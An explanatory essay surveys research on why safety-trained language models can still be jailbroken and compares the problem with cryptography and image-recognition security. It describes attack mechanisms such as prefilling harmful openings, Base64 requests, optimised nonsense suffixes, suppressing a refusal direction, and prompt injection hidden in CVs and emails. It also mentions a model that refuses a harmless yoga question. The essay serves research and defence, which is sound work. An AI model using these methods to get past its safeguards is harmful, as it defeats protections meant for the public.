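# Why safety-trained AI models can still be jailbroken, and how the problem compares with cryptography and software security

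## What is safety training, and what would make a model secure?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The companies that build these models want them to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches an already trained model to refuse such requests or answer them safely. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards and produces the output they are meant to prevent. Users began finding jailbreaks soon after chatbots were released to the public, and researchers still find them in late 2026, though the best-protected models now take far more effort to break than the weakest.

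### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and has the model predict each fragment, or token, from the ones before it. After every prediction, training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that really came next a little more probable. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was pretrained on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Predicting text about chemistry is easier with some grasp of chemistry, so pretraining leaves a great deal of knowledge in the weights. A pretrained model has no settled habit of refusing, however. It continues a dangerous question the way similar documents continue,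 perhaps with an answer and perhaps with more questions.

Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. In the simplest version, which Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, describe, developers write examples of requests that break the rules, attach the response they want, and train on the pairs. This is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a wanted answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the procedure minimises

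loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given everything before it. The loss is small when the wanted answer is the one the model would probably have written. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful prompts paired with refusals, and reports from earlier work that a refusal share of about 5% is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. A small dose goes a long way, at least on requests that resemble the examples.

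Writing out a model answer for every situation is laborious, and judging between two answers is easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the language model's weights to raise

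average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. Raters who follow the developer's rules prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, so such refusals earn high scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, usually following a written set of principles. In preference optimisation, developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one.

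The method used to train a model to refuse affects the internal computation behind its refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found this when they trained three open-weight models in three ways: by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and by preference optimisation. Each method had at least one of three weaknesses: its refusals depended on a few fragile components, it reduced general capability, or its refusals could not be corrected with small edits. The models had eight or nine billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the results are more a warning about the methods than a measurement of the leading systems.

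All these methods change which answer the model gives, but none has a term for deleting what it knows. The distance penalty even favours leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Developers want to preserve this knowledge because the chemistry in a question about poisons is also the chemistry in a pharmacology exam. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gives a controlled example in which models from three families were trained to decline first questions they could not answer and then harmful requests. The models learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability and their accuracy on factual questions. When the order was reversed, they refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost a good deal of their general ability and factual accuracy. Refusal training can therefore damage knowledge by accident, and the experimenters kept the version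 that avoided this, as a commercial developer would.

Evidence from a much larger model is consistent with this. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" variants of its models, with the training in harmlessness reduced or left out, to see what the models are capable of. In a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting, Anthropic gave the helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 a median score of 29.5 out of 32 for execution. The fully trained model refused the task. The model's skill at running campaigns came from the rest of its training, and safety training determined whether it would use that skill. Successful jailbreaks also show that knowledge remains after safety training. A prompt that merely rephrases a question cannot supply a correct and detailed answer, so the answer must already have been in the weights.

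### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) defines a jailbreak formally. Let M be a safety-trained model and P a harmful prompt that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to P and sends the model the result, P′ = T(P). T can be almost anything, including a role-play, a translation, a string of characters found by a computer search, or a conversation that approaches the subject over many turns. The model returns a response R = M(P′). A human or automated judge then compares R with P, and the jailbreak has succeeded if R fulfils the intent of P. The judge uses the original prompt because T may have made the request unrecognisable. This also excludes cases where the model goes along with the disguise but produces nothing useful.

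Some jailbreaks work on only one question, while a universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on nearly all of them. Organisations define "universal" differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or surrounding software that lets a user interact with the model as though it had no safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. A technique that worked on 80% of requests but failed on the hardest 20% would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but arguably not by Anthropic's. A developer's report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore has to be read alongside the definition used.

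Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is a different attack from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. Applications built on language models usually combine the developer's instructions and some outside text in a single prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV includes a line, hidden from human readers, that tells the model to approve the candidate for interview. If the model obeys, text that the recruiter supplied as data has acted as a command.

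Jailbreaks and prompt injection differ in who the attacker and the victim are. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who types directly to the model and wants something the developer forbids, and any victims are people outside the conversation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the indirect form of prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later retrieves. In this form, the user is usually the victim. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who will open the email and can send it to many people.

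Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a systematic study of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal, defeating the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. Getting a model to produce forbidden content when it is used outside any application is only a jailbreak, since there is no instruction to override. An attacker who hides a command in a web page so that someone else's assistant writes malicious code may be doing both.

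### The model and the safeguards around it

The public rarely uses a commercial model without safeguards beyond safety training. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Classifiers, which are separate detectors, screen requests or answers and can block a response. Providers also monitor accounts and set rules about who may have access. Safety training is the only one of these safeguards built into the model's weights.

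Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable went to the general public with classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model. Mythos went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of those safeguards lifted, so it may fully answer a question about hacking that Fable's classifiers would divert. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions it announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

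Even the system prompt makes a measurable difference. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests in seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses on its own website. Failures fell from about one request in nineteen to fewer than one in two hundred, with no change to the weights. Both figures exclude the classifiers and monitoring. A refusal rate or a jailbreak therefore applies to a particular configuration. For this reason, testers sometimes test the layers separately. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute helpful-only models and prototypes of its safeguards, and switched off selected protections so that the institute could probe the others.

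### Threat models and access

No system is secure against everything, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. For language models, the most important difference between attackers is their access to the model. A white-box attacker sees the weights and can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the probability of a forbidden answer, then use the results to find a prompt that works. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still learn from refusals and practise on a similar model whose weights are public. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue need only black-box access.

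Access can also fall between these extremes, as the institute's work with OpenAI shows. With open-weight models, the developer has published the weights, so anyone who downloads them has white-box access and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Xu and colleagues exclude such retraining from their threat model, along with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. These limits are reasonable for a study of prompts, but a defence that does well within them may still fail against someone who has the weights.

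A good threat model is specific enough to test. In one of Anthropic's internal evaluations, the attacker is a helpful-only model that tries to elicit offensive hacking from the protected model. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to try a different approach. Each task has a concrete goal that a program can check. The same safeguards could score quite differently if the attacker were allowed 40 calls or 40,000.

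### Average-case and worst-case behaviour

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which an attack works. The same test can produce very different rates depending on which of the two is counted.

Suppose a developer tests a model on ordinary harmful requests, written without any tricks, and it refuses 99.9% of them. An attacker who wants an answer to one request then keeps rewording it. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.999ᵏ. That passes one half at about 700 attempts and reaches 99.3% at 5,000, which a simple script can send unattended. If exactly one of the 5,000 works, the attacker has the answer, whether the success rate is reported as 0.02% of attempts or 100% of requests.

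Treating attempts as independent is crude, because rewordings of one request tend to fail together, which slows the attacker down. On a prompt injection benchmark reported by Anthropic, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen, where independent attempts would give about 1.5%. For the older Fable 5, the rate rose from 0.6% to 6.5%, against an expected 8.6%. But those attempts came from a fixed stock of known attacks. A person who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt can succeed more often than independence would predict. An attacker who finds a prompt that works reliably can also reuse it or post it on a forum, and the 99.9% figure doesn't apply to those later uses.

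The refusal rate measures a model's average-case behaviour, which is the average probability of harmful output over some collection of typical requests. Security depends on its worst-case behaviour, which is the highest probability of harmful output for any prompt that the threat model lets an attacker send. A low average puts almost no limit on that maximum, because a prompt that no ordinary user would type doesn't affect the average, even if it produces harmful output every time.

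Strictly speaking, a model would be secure if no prompt within the threat model produced the forbidden output. Developers aim for less. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and tries to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures robustness in dollars, as the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools. Both are still worst-case standards, but they allow a successful prompt to exist if finding it would cost more than the attacker can afford or would expose the attacker.

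Other branches of security have met standards of this kind and still do. Banks and governments still encrypt their data with AES, a cipher that the United States adopted as a standard in 2001 and that cryptographers have publicly tried to break ever since. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, was once common on websites. David C notes that it is now rare because programmers can write queries in a way that stops the database from treating input as a command. But Williams-King and colleagues point out that errors in how programs handle memory remain the most common type of reported software vulnerability after decades of research. Still, some systems have withstood skilled and well-funded attackers for decades, and the people who built them can explain why. Language model developers have money, talent and strong reasons to want the same, but none of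 them has built a model that withstands attacks this well.

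## Why does safety training fail against adversarial prompts?

Within months of ChatGPT's release, users were sharing jailbreaks on social media, but nobody had systematically explained why they worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested these hypotheses by using them to design new attacks, which they tried on the best commercial models of the time. Later researchers studied the internals of open-weight models and proposed further explanations, which partly overlap with these two.

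### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model is trained with at least three aims. Pretraining rewards likely continuations of text, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards refusing certain requests. An attacker can exploit these competing objectives by writing a prompt for which a refusal would score badly on the first two. In one such attack, Wei and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic acceptance. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue from that acceptance, and in the text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic acceptance.

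To test whether the conflict explained the attacks' success, the researchers changed the attacks slightly. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to seven of 32 harmful requests (22%) with the enthusiastic opening, but to only two (6%) with a plain greeting instead. Another attack, whose rules excluded the usual words of refusal, worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. The samples are small, but both comparisons suggest that the conflict mattered.

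Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model gains abilities in pretraining that its safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining uses an enormous variety of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, most of them ordinary requests in ordinary language. One ability left uncovered is reading Base64, a standard code that writes data as a string of letters and digits. In experiments where both request and answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, not because it was safer but because its output was too confused to classify for 91% of the requests.

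The full experiment tested 30 methods, including controls. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so they were among the cases the developers had tried hardest to cover. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when they were asked plainly, and Claude answered none. Attacks that combined several techniques worked best, succeeding on up to 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and every request succeeded on each model with at least one attack. On 317 further requests, which the experimenters had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. These models are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest. The figures also count any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was too inaccurate to be dangerous.

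Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it, including those that worked on GPT-4. Claude even refused a harmless request that used the same role-play framing. But other attacks still worked on Claude for every one of the 32 requests, so the training had done little to protect it against attacks it didn't target.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. The training objective rewards the model both for refusing and for staying close to its starting point, and these goals conflict whatever the model's size. More capable models can also read more codes, languages and formats, all of which safety training would have to cover. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that the safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, so that a filter can, for example,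 read a request written in Base64 and block it.

The evidence for this account is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so the researchers inferred the gaps in it from which attacks worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) looks for support in attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time, on the theory that the combined prompt falls outside what safety training covered. But combining techniques may also sharpen the conflict between objectives, and the strongest attacks of 2023 mixed techniques that exploit each cause, so the success of combined attacks is poor evidence for one cause over the other.

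### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared the safety-trained version of a model with the base version, token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. At position k of an answer y to a prompt x, it is

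D(k) = Σ p_safe(v | x, y₍<k₎) × log [ p_safe(v | x, y₍<k₎) / p_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

where y₍<k₎ stands for the tokens before position k and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only two tokens, one that complies with a harmful request and one that refuses it. At the first position, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the safety-trained model gives them 0.02 and 0.98. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.80), or about 1.48. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the base model gives 0.90 and 0.10, and the safety-trained model gives 0.88 and 0.12. The divergence there is only about 0.002, so safety training has barely changed the model's predictions at that point.

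Real models showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, then compared how the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B predicted each token of those answers. The two versions' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model would.

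They call this shallow safety alignment, and a line of algebra explains why ordinary testing can miss it. Write a harmful answer h as its first token h₁ followed by the remainder. Then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(remainder | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, so a tester who samples answers from the beginning will never see that answer. But if an attacker gets the first token into place, the model will always produce the rest.

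A model can look safe just by starting its answers with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. When the experimenters supplied a refusal opening to the base model, which had no safety training, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Harmful openings had the opposite effect. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and given forty tokens, in 57.0%. This helps explain why an instruction to open enthusiastically could weaken GPT-4's safeguards so much.

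Standard training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after the opening words of an answer. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making steps and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the reward model has almost nothing there to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the wanted token, and it pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, but if it already gives a later word 0.98 because the rest of the refusal is predictable, the push is only 0.02. The paper's theorem assumes that these later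 probabilities approach 1. In the two Llama models measured, they rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of 1, so the theorem describes a tendency of training rather than an exact law.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote the unnatural examples that people leave out. They paired 256 harmful instructions with answers that start with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turn into a refusal. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples together with ordinary instructions. This lowered attack success rates, measured as the share of responses that were harmful.

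| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Nonsense suffix found by computer search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining reduced Llama's general ability only slightly, as its win rate against an older reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance improved most against the attack that most resembled the new training examples, and the suffix found by search still worked nearly one time in five.

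*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later put this kind of training through a harsher test. It gave a trained Gemma-2-9B model the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the length of the longest fragment in the original recipe. The model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most about 1% for ordinary Gemma. The training did not help against AutoDAN, an attack that works through the wording of the prompt, which succeeded on 94% of requests with the extra training and 92% without. A Llama-2 model did become more robust to prompt attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests. Fifty steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid most of Gemma's gain, cutting its refusal rate after 100 tokens of harmful answer from 90% to 10%.

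The problem extended beyond small open models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time once Zhang and colleagues had supplied 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a response that turned harmless without using one would have counted as a failure. Even so, the drop from almost complete refusal is probably too large for the counting rule alone to explain.

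Depth may also be the wrong goal. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could turn a model back towards a harmful answer even after a long refusal. They think this happens because language models continue whatever is already under way, which is usually what a user wants. A robust model would need to be able to abandon a harmful answer at any point.

Newer training methods change more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 with the baseline method to 9.0 with the new one. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a reduction of 9.0 makes a token about 8,000 times less likely. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses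 to harmful requests and little change on general ones. Yet *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, and its own method moves most of the divergence to an assessment that the model writes before it commits to answering. Shallowness therefore seems to be the default result of ordinary training, though developers can avoid it with effort. These measurements show only how much the probabilities changed on a chosen set of answers, and an attacker can look for others.

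### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found one direction in each model that controlled refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed activity along this direction, and refused harmless requests when they added it. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health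 benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Suppressing the direction did little to the models' other abilities, so refusal was almost separate from the mechanisms that produce answers. The largest Llama 3 model in the study dropped from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics, and from 61.8% to 59.5% on a test of truthfulness.

Refusal that depends on one direction is brittle because anything that lowers activity along that direction may switch refusal off, and a prompt alone can lower it. Arditi and colleagues examined a nonsense suffix that jailbroke a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Adding the suffix to harmful requests reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless ones, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The model's attention heads, which move information between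 tokens, had shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one small model, so it shows one way such attacks can work but doesn't establish that they all work this way.

Even in the original data, the single direction did not fully explain refusal. Suppressing it in Llama-2 70B produced harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without the model's standard system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, but to only 4.4% when the prompt was included. The researchers also warned that their result might not extend to larger proprietary models, and that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

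In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used an optimisation method to search for refusal directions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found several that worked independently of one another, and also found cones in which every direction controlled refusal. A cone here is the set of all directions that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones.

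*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two pictures. It compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with a crime, declining a task beyond the model's abilities and asking for missing information. The corresponding directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But adding activity along any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, while the model still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests. The worry about brittleness therefore largely remains, because refusal has many parts but the safety-related ones can still mostly be switched off together.

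Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what triggers refusal in OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes snapshots from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and post-training preserved it apart from one rotation. The refusal direction was almost entirely a product of post-training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong. Removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing but barely changed its score on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75). The causal test covers only this model, and others behaved differently. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on moral content more broadly, and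 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the model's written reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply.

A model can comply with a harmful request even when its internal activity registers the harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 that found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, and concluded that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the internal sign of harm persists. Zhang and colleagues put this to practical use by inserting the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then training a simple classifier on the activations at those markers. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless continuations with more than 99.5% accuracy, even while the models were writing the harmful text.

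### The knowledge behind the refusal

All these explanations assume that the model retains its dangerous knowledge after safety training, which is what makes a failure to refuse dangerous. Fine-tuning experiments show how easily refusal can be removed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples, and its share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. That is too little training to teach a model how to carry out crimes across eleven categories, so nearly all of that ability must have been there before. The harmless fine-tuning that undid Gemma's extra safety training also suggests this, and it is more worrying because it can happen without anyone intending harm.

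Williams-King and colleagues compare the situation to internet routing, which engineers designed without much thought for security and have been trying to secure ever since. Safety fine-tuning is also added after the model is built, and the model can act on far more inputs than fine-tuning can cover. An attacker needs to find only one unblocked route to the dangerous knowledge. Because the model retains that knowledge, failed refusals matter and its other weaknesses are worth exploiting. But this doesn't explain why a particular prompt gets through, since a model could in principle hold dangerous knowledge behind a refusal that never failed.

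### Strange inputs and unspecified behaviour

Some jailbreaks consist of text no person would write, and others are readable appeals. *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a post on an AI safety forum, separates attacks by what they exploit and argues that the two kinds need different remedies.

"Cognition attacks" exploit the model's internal machinery. The circuits that make a model useful can combine in pathological ways on odd inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. A search guided by the model's weights can find one that suppresses refusal, as in the Qwen experiment. The right response is still clear, because adding gibberish to a request for a bomb recipe doesn't change the request.

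"Generalization attacks" exploit situations that training did not settle. In the post's example, a user asks how to build a bomb because someone has threatened to kill them unless they build one. Thousands of examples of refusing ordinary harmful questions do not determine what the model should do here, and two thoughtful people might disagree about it. The model will still respond in some way, and an attacker can try different stories until one gets an answer.

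The post suggests that rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, because a paraphrase destroys a delicate string of characters, but not against a sad story, which survives paraphrase. More and better training data should steadily improve behaviour on the stories, but its effect on cognition attacks is less clear. The post offers no experiments to test these expectations. Its sorting of borderline cases is also debatable. It puts Base64 among the cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues used it as their leading example of a gap in training coverage. Their reading seems better for GPT-4, which had learned to follow Base64 instructions normally and had probably never seen an example of refusing them.

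*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes when the surface form of a request changes but its intent does not. Its method trains the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. That suits gibberish and other disguises that leave the plain request easy to identify. The bomb threat is harder because someone must first decide whether the story changes the request or only disguises it. The method was also trained on 100 requests with a particular kind of disguise and tested on another 100 in the same format, so it's unclear how well it would work against a new kind.

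### How far the explanations compete

Many of these accounts are compatible because they describe the same event at different levels. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that requiring models to answer questions about hazardous knowledge with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, suppresses refusal. One could equally call this a conflict between following instructions and refusing, or a case of shallow training, since the format rules out the opening words on which refusal depends. The paper itself examines the effect through the refusal direction, which it confirms still controls refusal in the two models it used, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

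These explanations do conflict if one of them is taken to be complete. If shallow training were the only problem, Gemma's deeper training should have weakened AutoDAN, but it did not. If the only problem were a failure to detect harm, a jailbroken model should carry no internal sign of harm, but it often does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) suggests that whether this sign remains depends on the attack. In an exploratory test, role-play and changes of tense left the model's internal representation of harm in place, which fits competing objectives. Codes that the model could not read erased it, which fits mismatched generalisation. However, the results for individual techniques did not carry over from one model to another, and a code that the model can't read is of little use to an attacker, who needs one that the model reads well enough to answer but not well enough to refuse.

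Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 known single-message attacks on eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The most effective attacks were role-play, templates, and wrappers that put the request inside a required structure. Most of these leave the request readable and surround it with instructions, so competing objectives still seem to be a problem in 2026. The coverage of safety training matters too, since Wei and colleagues had listed unusual output formats as an example of mismatched generalisation.

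Results in that benchmark differed greatly by model size. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, gave unsafe responses about 21 percentage points more often under attack than without one. Three of the five larger models gave them less often under attack. Maple and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the automated judges, failure to understand the disguised requests, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak instead of its content. Such refusals would repeat what Claude v1.3 did with role-play in 2023. The attacks were already public, so developers could have trained against them, and the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle new attacks.

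The evidence for the leading commercial models is less direct, because outsiders cannot inspect their weights. Retained capability certainly applies to them, as the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed. Competing objectives very probably apply too, since developers still train one model both to help and to refuse. Coverage remains imperfect, since Claude Fable 5.1 failed on some plainly harmful requests, and more often without its system prompt. Shallow training and a single refusal direction are less certain to apply, because the best evidence for them comes from smaller or older models, and developers with access to the weights can measure both faults and train against them.

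## Why have so many published defences been broken?

A developer who finds a weakness in safety training can train against it, add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, but must then check that the repair works. Many published defences for language models had nearly perfect test results but failed once someone who knew how they worked attacked them. Researchers in image recognition had already seen this happen, on a simpler problem and over a longer period, and their experience explains much of what went wrong.

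### Adversarial examples in image recognition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. Given a network f that labels images, an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

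where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. A standard optimisation routine found an approximate solution for every image they tried, on every network. People could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals, but one network labelled a whole series of them "ostrich". Ordinary noise did much less damage. Random noise that left handwritten digits barely readable still allowed a network to get 51% of them right, while the far less distorted adversarial versions reduced its accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so an attacker could prepare them without access to the target.

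Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a model's score for a label is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value up or down by 0.03 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.17, because most of the changes cancel. Moving each value by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9.2. Changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large effect. This explanation led to a fast way of making adversarial examples. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it to train networks to label such examples correctly, a technique known as adversarial training.

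Researchers needed a common test to compare defences, and the most popular one uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the range. A model's robust accuracy is then

the share of test images x, with true label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

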